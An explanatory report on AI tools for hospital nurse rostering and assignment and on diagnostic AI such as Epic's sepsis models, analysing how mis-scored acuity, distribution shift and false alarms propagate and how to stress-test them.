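# AI agents in nurse assignment and medical diagnosis: how they fail and how to test their fragility

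## What the two kinds of system do and what fragility means

Hospitals use two kinds of software that affect whether a patient gets the right care in time. One deals with how many nurses a ward has, which shifts they work and which patients each of them looks after. The other deals with illness and includes scores that warn of deterioration, programs that read scans, and systems built on large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that can work through a diagnosis. Both kinds use the patient's electronic record, so a mistake in one can end up in the other. Fragility analysis measures how fast harm grows as conditions get worse, for example when four nurses call in sick instead of one. It isn't yet standard practice for either kind of software.

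### Three staffing decisions

People say "scheduling" for what are really three decisions, which different people usually make at different times.

The staffing level is the number of nurses, or nursing hours, that a ward gets for a shift. Hospitals have traditionally set it using a nurse-to-patient ratio or a staffing grid, a table that lists the nursing hours for each number of patients on the ward. Managers have then adjusted it by hand. Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, describes its old routine as pulling figures from several sources, making phone calls at all hours and holding ad hoc meetings.

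The roster sets in advance which nurses work which shifts. Nurse managers drew it up, and when a shift opened up, they used spreadsheets, group chats and one-off phone calls to fill it, according to Hypepotamus' *Nurse Scheduling Is Messy. Atlanta’s vflok Built an AI Copilot*.

Nurse assignment means deciding which nurse on a shift looks after which patients. Traditionally, the charge nurse, who runs the ward during that shift, makes this decision. In *Sentara Health team creates nursing tool to more evenly distribute workload*, Siwicki describes how charge nurses at one American hospital group used their judgement, considering how many patients and staff they had and where on the ward the patients were. One nurse could end up with several very demanding patients at once.

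It is useful to distinguish rosters, staffing levels and assignments because they allow different amounts of time to fix a mistake. A manager may have weeks to repair a bad roster, but only hours to find another nurse when the staffing level is too low. A bad assignment can hurt a patient even on a ward that has plenty of nurses.

Most of the software now on wards for these decisions either forecasts or optimises. A forecaster estimates a quantity, such as tomorrow's patient numbers. Cleveland Clinic's tool, built with the data company Palantir, shows nurse managers the open beds and projects nursing numbers for the shift, week or month. *Vitalize secures $31M to scale AI-powered operating system for hospital staffing* (Landi, 2026) describes a start-up whose product forecasts demand and automates staffing. An optimiser searches possible arrangements for the one that scores best under a set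 of rules. UnityAI, another start-up, sells one that computes the best schedule given staff credentials, preferences and expected patients. Fierce Healthcare's *UnityAI builds out agentic AI for staffing operations* reports that it runs at about 120 outpatient sites.

These products have spread quickly. By the end of 2025, Ochsner Health, based in New Orleans, had installed one staffing and scheduling platform in every inpatient nursing unit of its 47 hospitals. *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) reports nurses' complaints that their shift preferences were ignored under Timpani, the hospital chain HCA's scheduling tool.

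Software for nurse assignment is more modest. TechTarget's *Using AI to balance nursing workloads in infusion centers* describes a tool used at UCSF Health in San Francisco, in the centres where outpatients receive treatments such as chemotherapy by drip. The tool proposes a nurse for each patient, and the charge nurse accepts or rejects the proposal.

### Three kinds of diagnostic AI

Diagnostic AI is software that flags, ranks or names a patient's condition. Early-warning scores are the simplest kind. For the Modified Early Warning Score, experts chose how many points to give for abnormal pulse, breathing, blood pressure, temperature and alertness, and the nurse is meant to call for help when the total is high. Newer scores come from statistical models fit to past patients' records, and they give a probability instead of a total.

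*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), an inventory of the AI tools that nurses meet at work, leaves out the fixed-point scores because they don't learn patterns from data. That distinction is sensible for an inventory of AI but matters less for studying failures on a ward, since both kinds of score set off the same alarm and a nurse has to respond. They differ in how they fail. A learned score depends on the patients in its training data, so it can go wrong when the ward's patients stop resembling them (a distribution shift). A fixed score can also go out of date, but anyone can add up the points and see how it was reached.

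Image readers take a scan and return a finding. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, use a chest X-ray model as their example of single-step inference, in which nothing happens after the prediction until a person acts on it.

Language-model systems can continue past a first answer by questioning a patient, choosing tests, reading the results and reaching a conclusion. According to Dinc and Ardic, a system told to evaluate a patient for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, has to determine which tests to order, in what sequence, and how to interpret them. The best-known research system for questioning patients is AMIE, which holds diagnostic conversations. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (Hasan, Salman and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations in which AMIE outperformed physicians on several measures.

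### What makes software an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes several steps towards a goal, using tools or records, without a person directing each step. Vendors use the word loosely. A rough test is whether the software goes on to do something else by itself after its first output. An early-warning score doesn't, and neither does the X-ray reader, however accurate it is.

Dinc and Ardic divide agent behaviour into planning, action, reflection and memory. Planning splits a goal into steps. Action carries them out, for instance by querying the patient record or running a calculation. Reflection checks the result, such as whether a lab value is missing, and memory keeps the context from one step or visit to the next. Their example is an agent asked to optimise a patient's blood-thinning treatment. It retrieves the guidelines, assesses the bleeding risk, checks for drug interactions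 and recommends a monitoring plan.

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for medical imaging, classifies agents by how much they do without a clinician. A clinician must confirm every output of an assisted agent. A cooperative agent breaks up a task and calls on tools itself, but a clinician reviews the result before anyone acts on it. A fully autonomous agent would run the whole workflow, from checking image quality to scheduling the follow-up, and call a human only for exceptions. According to the survey, no current system is fully autonomous.

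On the staffing side, agents built on language models used to appear mostly in research papers, many of which concern patients' appointments rather than nurses' shifts. Hasan and colleagues built an appointment-booking agent that completed 91.8% of its tasks across 680 synthetic scenarios. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Radiotherapy Patient Scheduling* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT on a simulated year of 1,400 new radiotherapy patients and three machines, and its schedules met every feasibility rule in the scenarios evaluated. ChatGPT wasn't an agent by the test above, because it had no tools and returned each schedule in a single response. The simulation also left out cancellations, machine breakdowns and emergency additions, which are the stressors a fragility analysis would apply.

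That description is now out of date for rosters. Wellstar Health System in Georgia announced it was extending a tool named Swift from a three-hospital pilot to all 11 of its hospitals and more than 8,000 nurses. HRTech Edge, a trade publication, describes Swift as a scheduling copilot based on a large language model. When a nurse texts asking to drop a shift, Swift identifies nurses likely to take it, messages them, checks their qualifications against the hospital's rules, gets the approvals and updates the roster. Swift counts as an agent because it uses tools to carry out several steps.

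The evidence on how well Swift works is thin. Rayburn, in *Wellstar Health System Rolls Out the Swift™ AI Scheduling Copilot*, reports that nurse managers spent 96% less time on schedule changes during the pilot, but Wellstar's venture arm published that figure and also helped found the company behind Swift. It is also unclear whether a manager still approves each change, which an analyst would want to settle early. Rayburn describes each transaction, including approvals, as fully automated, whereas Hypepotamus says that Swift obtains the necessary approvals, which sounds more like a manager giving them.

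Among other vendors, UnityAI is developing agents to process call-offs and coordinate shift swaps, and Hallmark Health Care Solutions has announced agents that answer managers' questions about the next day's unfilled shifts. No comparable deployment is known for nurse assignment, where the software suggests assignments and the charge nurse still decides.

### Where the two systems meet

The two kinds of system are connected by the acuity score, a number for how much nursing care a patient needs. *Tool for Nursing Acuity Measurement* points out that two patients with the same condition on the same ward can need very different amounts of care. A fixed nurse-to-patient ratio ignores this difference, which an acuity score is meant to capture.

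The simplest acuity scores come from forms. *Strategic Optimization of Nurse-Patient Ratios Across Units and Shifts* describes a form with ten yes-or-no items worth one point each, where a total of 1 to 3 means low acuity and 7 to 10 means high. A hospital can then convert scores into nurse hours. The classification system in *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes* assigns each of its ten categories a required number of nurse hours per patient per day.

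Suppose a ward has 12 patients who each need 5 nursing hours a day and 8 who each need 9. The ward needs 60 + 72 = 132 hours, or eleven 12-hour nurse shifts. If the score wrongly places four of the heavier patients in the lighter group, the calculated need drops by 16 hours to 116, which ten shifts will cover. The ward is then one nurse shift short, and the manager can't tell from the figures on the screen because they still add up.

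Newer scores don't need a form, because the record system computes them. Womack, Warren and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Electronic Health Record–Generated Work Intensity Scores and Nurse Perceptions*, studied the score in Epic, a widely used record system. Its rules give points for things like medications, wounds, drains, airways and admissions, and take the frequency of care tasks from clinicians' orders and nurses' charting. The researchers compared 2,521 nurse-level scores with the nurses' own ratings of whether their assignment was appropriate. Higher scores went with worse ratings, but only weakly (correlations between −0.09 and −0.23). The correlations may be weak partly because about 95% of the ratings were favourable, which left little variation to predict.

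So which links in the chain from diagnosis to staffing exist in real products?

Charting and orders feed into the acuity score, which in turn informs nurse assignment. Both links are well documented, the first in Epic and in the score that Sentara's staff built. Charge nurses use Sentara's score in more than 100 inpatient units across 12 hospitals. Houston Methodist's *Workload Score Column Now Available* recommends a similar score for assignments but reminds charge nurses that it doesn't replace their discretion.

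The evidence for the next step, from acuity score to staffing level, is less complete. *Identifying relationship between patient acuity indicators and nurse workload* says that patient classification systems, such as the commercial product AcuityPlus, turn acuity scores into staffing recommendations. Sentara converted its scores into nursing hours and compared them with its staffing grids, but it did this to check the tool, not to set the number of nurses.

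No direct link from a diagnostic AI's risk score to an acuity score is documented for any of these products. Epic's rules do have a category for "risks", but Womack and colleagues don't say whether it includes predictions from an AI model. Diagnostic AI can still affect the acuity score indirectly, through doctors' orders. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to order blood tests and hourly observations, those orders raise the score. If the software misses the sepsis and nobody else spots it, nobody places those orders and the patient appears to need little nursing.

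### Correlated failure, cascading failure and fragility

Correlated failures are failures that occur together more often than chance allows, usually because they share a cause. Suppose an update to a hospital group's acuity software accidentally drops the points for tracheostomy care (looking after a breathing tube in the neck). The software will then underestimate, on the same night, how much nursing every ward with such patients needs. If two wards each had an independent 5% chance of being short of nurses on a given night, both would be short about one night in 400. If this happens every month, the hospital should look for a shared cause.

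In a cascading failure, a failure in one part causes failures in others. Late charting could plausibly start one. UCLA Health's *Nurses’ feedback drives evolution of workload acuity tool* lists late or missing documentation among the reasons the acuity score and the nurse's own view of a patient disagreed. A nurse who is too busy to chart may therefore get a low score for her patients, be given a heavier assignment because of it, and then chart even later. Adding a manual check between the score and the assignment can stop this cascade, but it won't stop a correlated failure, such as a faulty update that reaches every ward at once.

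A stressor is any change that strains the system, and fragility is how steeply harm rises as a stressor grows. In the following example of two imaginary wards, harm is the number of late patient observations on a shift.

| Nurses absent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late observations, ward A | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Late observations, ward B | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |

With one nurse absent, ward B looks safer. With two absent the wards are level, and with four absent ward B has twice as many late observations as ward A. The average number of absences doesn't show this difference. If both wards alternate between nights with nobody absent and nights with four absent, the average is two absences, for which the table shows 4 late observations in either ward. Ward A does average 4 late observations a night, but ward B averages 8.

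That gap between the harm at average stress and the average harm is the central idea that fragility analysis takes from Nassim Nicholas Taleb, author of *Antifragile* (2012). For something fragile, one big shock does more damage than many small ones that add up to the same size. Fragility analysis also draws on earthquake engineering, where a fragility curve shows the probability that a building will suffer a given degree of damage at each strength of shaking. For a ward, staff absence could take the place of shaking, and the damage could be an understaffed shift, in which nursing hours fall short of patients' needs by more than a stated margin. A hospital can find out what four absences would do without first agreeing on how likely they are, just as an engineer can draw the curve without knowing when the next earthquake will come.

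(Readers from medicine may know the "fragility index" of clinical trials. It's unrelated. It counts how many patients' outcomes would have to change before a trial's statistically significant result stopped being significant, so it concerns the strength of a finding and not the behaviour of a system under strain.)

Jin and Lee (2025) make a related argument about AI safety in *Position*. They object to testing a system only once, on a fixed benchmark, before release, because conditions change afterwards and developers' models of the world have gaps. They also distinguish three properties that people often confuse: robustness, resilience and antifragility. In a hospital, a robust ward would keep its observations on time with two nurses absent. A resilient ward would fall behind but recover by the next shift. An antifragile ward would come out better prepared for the next shortage. Jin and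 Lee want AI systems to be antifragile. Fragility analysis is less ambitious, since it only measures how badly things go.

Their formal argument compares the plan that is truly best with the plan that looks best on the system's own picture of the world. The robustness gap Δ is the difference in real-world value between the two. Say the second plan looks better than the first by at most δ on the system's picture, that the picture misjudges the truly best plan by at most ε, and that it misjudges the chosen plan by at least c. Then, whenever c is larger than δ + ε,

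Δ ≥ c − (δ + ε).

Rostering software might give four simultaneous absences almost no probability, so that a very lean roster looks best. If it overrates that roster by 10 points on some scale of care quality, with δ = 2 and ε = 3, the hospital is at least 5 points worse off than it needed to be. Fine-tuning on ordinary nights won't correct this error, because it comes from nights that the software treats as almost impossible.

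Jin and Lee call such failures inevitable in complex systems, but their theorem doesn't show this. The theorem shows only that, in any setting with at least three states and two steps, one *can construct* a distorted picture that leads to a catastrophically bad plan. Whether the software in a particular hospital has such a picture is an empirical question. Jin and Lee's advice to apply the stress on purpose, in simulation or on a small scale, where staff can recover from the failures, is a reasonable way to find out.

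## How nurse-assignment software decides and where it goes wrong

Most nurse-assignment software treats assignment as an optimisation problem. It takes an acuity score for each patient and a list of the nurses on the shift, then searches for the arrangement that divides the scores most evenly among the nurses. *Integrated patient-to-room and nurse-to-patient assignment in hospital wards* (Brandt, Klein and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the research on such programs and found that balanced workloads are the most common goal. Even a perfect solution can overload a nurse, because the program balances scores that may not match the actual work.

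### The standard model

Write aₚ for the acuity score of patient p. Let xₙₚ be 1 if nurse n looks after patient p, and 0 otherwise. The software chooses the x values that make L, the heaviest workload on the shift, as small as possible, while obeying these rules:

- Σₙ xₙₚ = 1 for every patient p, so each patient has exactly one nurse.
- Σₚ aₚxₙₚ ≤ L for every nurse n, so no workload exceeds L.
- xₙₚ = 0 whenever nurse n lacks a skill that patient p needs.

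Continuity of care, which means keeping patients with nurses who already know them, can be a fixed rule or a penalty. With a penalty, the software minimises the heaviest workload, L, plus w for every patient who changes nurse. If w is 1, it moves a patient only when that lowers L by more than one point.

Researchers have varied the goal and the rules. Brandt and colleagues describe a model by Mullinax and Lawley for newborns in intensive care, which requires all of a nurse's babies to be in the same zone of the unit. The exact problem proved too hard to solve, so Mullinax and Lawley first decided how many nurses each zone would get and then assigned the babies within each zone. Other models minimise the variance of the workloads instead of the maximum. The choice matters if, for example, one patient alone needs 9 points. L can't fall below 9 in that case, so the standard model scores 8 and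 1 points for the other two nurses the same as 5 and 4.

The standard model can divide work unevenly when one patient's score is wrong. In a small example, six patients score 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, and two nurses are on shift. The scores add up to 12, so the best possible result is 6 points each, which the software reaches by giving each nurse one patient of each score. But one of the patients who scored 1 should have scored 4, perhaps because he has just come back from surgery and nobody has charted his drains yet. The screen shows 6 points each, while the true workloads are 9 and 6. All five ways to split the original scores evenly have this problem, because whichever nurse has the mis-scored patient gets the three missing points.

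With correct scores, the software would have given one nurse the patients needing 4, 3 and 1 and the other nurse those needing 3, 2 and 2, for workloads of 8 and 7. The bad score therefore added one of the three extra points on the more heavily loaded nurse. The other two were unavoidable with only two nurses on shift. An analyst who blames the software for all three will overestimate how much better scoring would help.

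The damage grows with the size of the error:

| True need of the patient scored 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest workload, planned with the wrong score | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Heaviest workload, planned with the correct score | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 |

When the score is wrong, one nurse gets all the work it misses, so the heaviest workload rises about twice as fast as it does when the score is right and the two nurses share the extra work.

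### Planning for scores that might be wrong

The standard model treats each score as exact. A stochastic model instead gives each patient several possible levels of need, with probabilities, and picks the assignment that does best on average across them. Punnakitikashem and colleagues built one that minimises excess workload, the work beyond what a nurse can do in the shift. According to Brandt and colleagues, Punnakitikashem's team compared it with random assignment, a rule of thumb and a model that uses each patient's average need.

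A model that uses average workloads can miss the risk of overloading a nurse. Suppose two nurses can each handle 10 points of work, and they have four patients. Two stable patients need 4 points each. Two surgical patients are equally likely to need 2 or 6, so they also average 4. If each nurse takes two patients, the average workloads are always 8 and 8, so the model rates every split equally. But if one nurse takes both surgical patients, and their needs vary independently, there is a one-in-four chance that both need 6 and she has 12 points of work. A stochastic model would find the split that gives each nurse one stable and one surgical patient, so neither ever has more than 10.

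In a robust model, the planner states how wrong the scores could be instead of giving probabilities, and the software minimises the heaviest workload in the worst case within that range. In the six-patient example, suppose both patients who scored 1 have just arrived, and the planner allows for either one of them, but not both, having a true score of 4. The software then gives one nurse both new arrivals and a patient who scored 3, and gives the other nurse the patients who scored 2, 2 and 3. The scores on the screen total 5 and 7, so the split looks unfair.

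| Heaviest true workload | Scores correct | One new arrival needs 4 | Both need 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split (1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 3) | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Robust split (1, 1, 3 and 2, 2, 3) | 7 | 8 | 11 |

If one score is wrong, the robust split does as well as a planner who knew the true scores, whichever of the two patients it was. When both scores are right, it does one point worse. If both are wrong (last column), it does worse than the naive split, because it put both doubtful patients with the same nurse. On a busy evening when nobody has time to chart, both new arrivals could easily have scores that are too low. So anyone checking a robust model should ask how many errors it allows for at once, as well as how large it lets each one be.

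### Learning assignments by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a different way to produce assignments. A program makes assignments in a simulation, gets a numerical reward for each one and gradually shifts towards choices that earn more. Koduri (2025), in *NurseSchedRL*, argues that this is better than training a program to copy past assignments, since many of those were compromises forced by staff shortages. NurseSchedRL is set in home care, so travel counts too. For each assignment of a nurse to a patient, the reward is

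The software scores an assignment as 2 + 5 × (number of matching skills) − 0.0005 × (distance in km) − 0.2 × (fatigue, from 0 to 1) + a bonus for continuity.

Koduri describes the fatigue term as accounting for the workforce's well-being, but it does little more than break ties. It subtracts at most 0.2 points, while each matching skill adds 5. If the other terms are equal, assigning an exhausted nurse with two of the skills a patient needs scores 4.8 points higher than assigning a fresh nurse with one.

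The program also has a filter that blocks impossible assignments. It checks that the nurse is available, the patient is waiting and the distance is within a limit, but it doesn't check skills. So a nurse with none of the skills a patient needs can get the assignment, and the program still earns nearly 2 points for it. The program takes the patient's urgency as an input, but the reward formula doesn't include it.

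Koduri reports less fatigue and better skill matches than with simpler methods, but only in simulation. The language model GPT-5 generated the data on the 40 nurses. Patients arrived at random at a constant average rate of one every two time steps, so the training included chance clusters but no sustained surge. During training, the total reward rose from about −32 to about +3. The formula above can't give a negative reward for any assignment within a plausible travel distance, so the simulation presumably applies other penalties. An analyst would need to find them in the code before trusting the program on a ward.

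### How the failures show on a ward

Late charting produces the error in the six-patient example. A nurse falls badly behind while the screen shows an even split, and a colleague who looks at the screen may conclude that she is slow. Once the charting catches up, a hospital can detect the error by recalculating what each patient's score should have been when the shift began and comparing it with the score the software used. That check won't find work that nobody ever charts. National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, says that automated acuity scores leave out many of the educational, psychosocial and emotional needs of patients and their families. The models often omit walking as well. Brandt and colleagues cite a detailed study by Acar and Butt in which nurses spent a substantial part of their time moving between locations, most often between patients'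 rooms and the nursing station.

The standard model also leaves out experience, so 6 points of work count the same for every nurse. Suppose a new graduate takes 50% longer than her experienced colleague to do the same work. An even 6–6 split then gives her the equivalent of 9 points, while giving her 5 and her colleague 7 would reduce the heavier workload to 7.5. With the even split, the experienced nurse will probably leave her own patients to help, so their medications may be late even though her workload looked reasonable on paper. The formula is easy to fix by replacing aₚ with a score aₙₚ that depends on the nurse as well as the patient. Brandt and colleagues summarise work by Sir and colleagues that used surveys to get scores of this kind. But a hospital would have to keep the scores up to date for every nurse, and nurses might reasonably object to being rated on how fast they work.

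Some models minimise cost directly. Marzouk and Kamoun's, for example, minimises the number of nurses used in a shift. With a limit of 6 points per nurse, the six patients need exactly two nurses, which leaves no spare capacity. With a third nurse, each workload would be 4 points, and the patient who truly needs 4 would raise one of them to 7 instead of 9. Hospitals do have to watch costs, and a third nurse would not be needed on many nights. But a model that minimises the number of nurses and takes the scores as exact will treat all spare capacity as waste, so shifts would run smoothly only until one thing went wrong.

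Staffing plans based on average demand fail at predictable times of day. If an emergency department needs four nurses in the morning and eight in the evening, scheduling six all day provides the right total hours but leaves it two nurses short every evening. Monthly reports of nursing hours wouldn't show the shortage.

Changes during a shift can also unbalance an assignment. Brandt and colleagues' model has patients arrive and leave only in the morning, between the night shift and the early shift. They say many real wards work this way, but not all do. Suppose both nurses in the example have 6 points, all correctly scored, when a new patient needing 4 comes up from the emergency department. If the rest of the assignment stays fixed, one nurse has 10 points and the other has 6. Moving a patient who scored 2 from the busier nurse to the other would give each 8 points, but that patient would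 change nurses in the middle of a shift, and the handover could lose information. A program that re-optimises after every admission will keep causing such handovers unless its continuity penalty is large enough to prevent them.

### Timpani

HCA's Timpani, the most heavily contested product in this area, handles rosters and staffing levels, not nurse assignment. But nurses' complaints about it match several of the failures above, and HCA has answered them publicly, so readers can compare the two accounts.

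HCA launched Timpani at nine sites in 2023. HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025) reports that Timpani's schedule generator runs millions of scenarios using staff preferences, competencies and scheduling rules. The article also says that HCA's nurses asked for the mix of experience and licences to take priority, and that Timpani ensures an appropriate mix. It doesn't say what measure Timpani uses to compare schedules, so an outsider can't tell how much weight cost has.

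HCA also says that Timpani saves managers a lot of time. Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules* gives an early figure from HCA's staff, a drop from 10–20 hours a month to one hour, with a manager reviewing each schedule. *HCA Healthcare's strategic approach to scaling artificial intelligence* puts the time at 2 to 3 hours per scheduling cycle for a tool used in more than 1,000 nursing departments. These savings are plausible, but they also leave managers much less time to notice a bad roster.

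Nurses' accounts are quite different. In October 2026 Twenter reported concerns about staffing at several HCA sites. In November the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, published Wells and Park's study of AI in nursing, which covers Timpani in depth. El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that they held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states between April and June, and a workshop with about 60 nurses in September. The participants said that Timpani had made nurses work six shifts in a row, ignored requests for days off and, in one case, left an intensive care shift severely short of staff.

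Every participant belonged to National Nurses United, which campaigns against the way hospitals use AI. Wells and Park acknowledge that they can't tell how common these experiences are, or whether they differ between for-profit, non-profit and public hospitals. HCA replied that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union aren't a reasonable measure of the tool's impact.

HCA is right that 16 volunteers can't show how often Timpani fails, since the company has about 100,000 nurses and uses the software in more than 130 hospitals. But for someone looking for ways the system could cause harm, one credible account of a dangerously short-staffed intensive care shift is enough reason to pull the records for that shift and check what the forecast was, who called in sick and whether anyone tried to change the plan.

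HCA's figures don't settle the dispute either. In 2025 it said that Timpani had met 98% of nurses' requests not to work on particular days. In its reply to the AI Now study, it said 98% of shift preferences were met, over millions of shifts a year, which may not be the same measure. Even 2% of a million requests is 20,000 refusals, and an overall average doesn't show whether they are spread across many units or concentrated in a few. More importantly, a nurse can get every day off she asked for and still work an understaffed shift. Answering the nurses would require data on the nursing hours needed and supplied on each shift, before and after Timpani was introduced.

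The two sides also disagree about who has the final say. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri, whom the study calls Luke, said that nobody at his facility could change the published schedule and that a team in Nashville controlled it, reachable only through the Timpani app. National Nurses United likewise claims that Timpani removes local managers from staffing decisions. HCA says that nursing leaders at its hospitals can change or override schedules when patients' needs require it. HCA's 2025 article gives the example of a director at a Tennessee hospital who promised her staff that she would review the schedules herself. Both accounts could be true, since managers may have the right to override schedules but find it hard to use at some sites. A log of who changed which schedules, and how soon, would show how often managers use that right.

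Nurses have also criticised Timpani at protests. At one in August 2026, a cardiac nurse in Asheville, North Carolina, said that it often recommends "a skeleton crew" and fails to consider specialised skills, according to Cardinal & Pine's *Asheville nurses protest AI software at NC's Mission Hospital*. Her point about skills and HCA's claim about the mix of experience and licences could both be true, because two nurses can have the same licence and years of service when only one of them can look after a patient on a particular heart device. Timpani can account for that difference only if its data records competencies in enough detail.

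In WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026), Amanda Hollingshead, an emergency nurse who joined a protest in Tampa, Florida, that December, said that her department now starts with fewer staff. She said that Timpani also creates partial shifts for agency nurses, which add people when the department doesn't need them and leave gaps at busy times. Planning for average demand would produce this pattern, but so could a good forecast if agency nurses filled only some of the shifts. Timpani forecasts staffing needs 30 days ahead, which is too early to know whether a particular afternoon will be unusually busy.

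At the same protest, the union cited a survey of 256 nurses who use Timpani as evidence that the software makes understaffed shifts more likely. Confirming this would take staffing records, because a survey can only show what nurses believe. The timing is also a reason for caution, because WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) reports that the union was starting contract talks at 18 of the 20 HCA facilities where it represents nurses. Palantir, which helped build Timpani, has previously called the union's claims baseless.

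### Letting nurses correct the software

The accept-or-reject tool at UCSF's infusion centres has caused much less trouble, but it also supports a much smaller decision. A charge nurse can use it to assign all of the day's patients or only the next one. Assigning one patient at a time suits a clinic whose busiest hours run from about 10 in the morning to 2 or 3 in the afternoon, because each assignment can reflect what has already happened that day. UCSF's director of nursing for infusion services told TechTarget that the tool had reduced workload inequities and burnout. She runs the service, so she isn't a neutral judge, but her account fits the design, since a charge nurse who knows that a patient is sicker than his score can fix the assignment right away.

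A nurse can challenge a score only if she understands it. At Keck Medicine of USC in Los Angeles, nurses threatened to picket over plans to bring in Clairvia, an acuity system from Oracle Health. They said it was far less clear than the old system about how it classified patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *‘I don’t ever trust Epic to be correct’*. Keck's leaders responded with a memo stating that only a licensed registered nurse could make the final call on the nursing hours needed, but this didn't address the complaint about clarity. *I’m a neurology ICU nurse*, by Kennedy and Cockerell, describes how an unclear score affected an intensive care nurse's work. The old system had rated a patient's need as low, medium or high. The new one gave seemingly random numbers with no upper limit, and nurses could no longer point to a score to argue that a patient needed his own nurse.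 This is one nurse's account, but it is plausible, because a nurse can't show that a 47 should have been a 60 without knowing what either number means.

In early 2024, National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 of its members. Half said their employer used software to calculate patient acuity from the electronic record. Of those, 69%, or about a third of all respondents, said the computer's score didn't match their own assessment. Members who distrust the software were probably more likely to respond, and the published result doesn't show how often the mismatches occurred or how large they were.

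In the Epic study by Womack and colleagues, nurses rated whether their assignment was appropriate, while the union asked whether the score was right. Nearly all of the ratings in the Epic study were favourable, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the union's result, because a ward can have good assignments despite bad scores if a charge nurse quietly corrects the scores every evening. If that happened in the study, the ratings reflect the charge nurse's judgement more than the quality of the software, and they could fall quickly if a hospital began to follow the scores automatically.

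UCLA Health got closer to the cause by examining why the scores differed from nurses' judgments, and found that late charting was one reason. A hospital that does this can tell whether to fix the formula or give its nurses time to chart.

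## How diagnostic AI goes wrong

Diagnostic AI reads the same patient record as nurse-assignment software, so late charting affects it too. Before testing for that effect, a hospital needs to know whether the system works at all on the hospital's own patients.

### Patients unlike the training data

A learned early-warning score gives weight to whatever correlated with the illness in past patients' records, including one hospital's practices, such as how soon its doctors order blood tests. After a distribution shift, the software still returns a number, and nothing on the screen shows that the number has become less reliable.

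The best-known example is Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.63, meaning the model had a 63% chance of scoring a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

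Epic reported an area under the curve (a measure of how well a model separates patients with a condition from those without it) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the alert threshold that Michigan used, the model's sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases it flags) was 33%, and its specificity (the share of patients without sepsis whom it doesn't flag) was 83%. At those rates, the model would have caught about 840 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, missed about 1,700 and raised about 6,100 false alarms.

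Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis but says that the billing codes it used to identify sepsis are imprecise. Two accuracy figures are directly comparable only if both studies defined the illness in the same way.

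The sepsis model used antibiotics as an input, and doctors give antibiotics because they already suspect an infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers gave it only data from before any tests or treatment. The model had apparently been picking up the doctors' suspicions. A hospital can test for this by judging the model only on the scores it gave each patient before a clinician first acted.

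In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can train further on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it over 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, while the first version ran silently in the background.

| Range across the four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
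|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, when the threshold catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version was better at every site. It also performed well (0.80–0.90) when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. But in August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version, and 95 used the second.

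The second version's performance still depends heavily on the hospital. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases without any error message. The model was weaker at the two large referral hospitals, whose patients had more complicated illnesses and tended to develop sepsis later. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

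Anyone running a local test also has to decide what counts as a success. At Michigan, 13% of the patients whom version 2 flagged had sepsis at some point in their stay. But the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and staff would have to check 69 high scores to find one patient who became septic within the next four hours. The published figures also can't include sepsis that everyone missed, since Wong, Currey and colleagues identified cases partly by the cultures and antibiotics that doctors ordered.

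### What extra false alarms cost

A distribution shift can give nurses more false alerts without detecting more cases. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It correctly flags 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 95 (10%) of the other 950, so nurses get 135 alerts. If specificity then falls to 80%, perhaps because the hospital has opened a cancer ward, nurses get 230 alerts, about 70% more, and still only 40 are true.

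| Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | All alerts | Nurse hours, at 10 minutes per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 95 | 135 | 22.5 |
| 80% | 40 | 190 | 230 | 38.3 |
| 70% | 40 | 285 | 325 | 54.2 |

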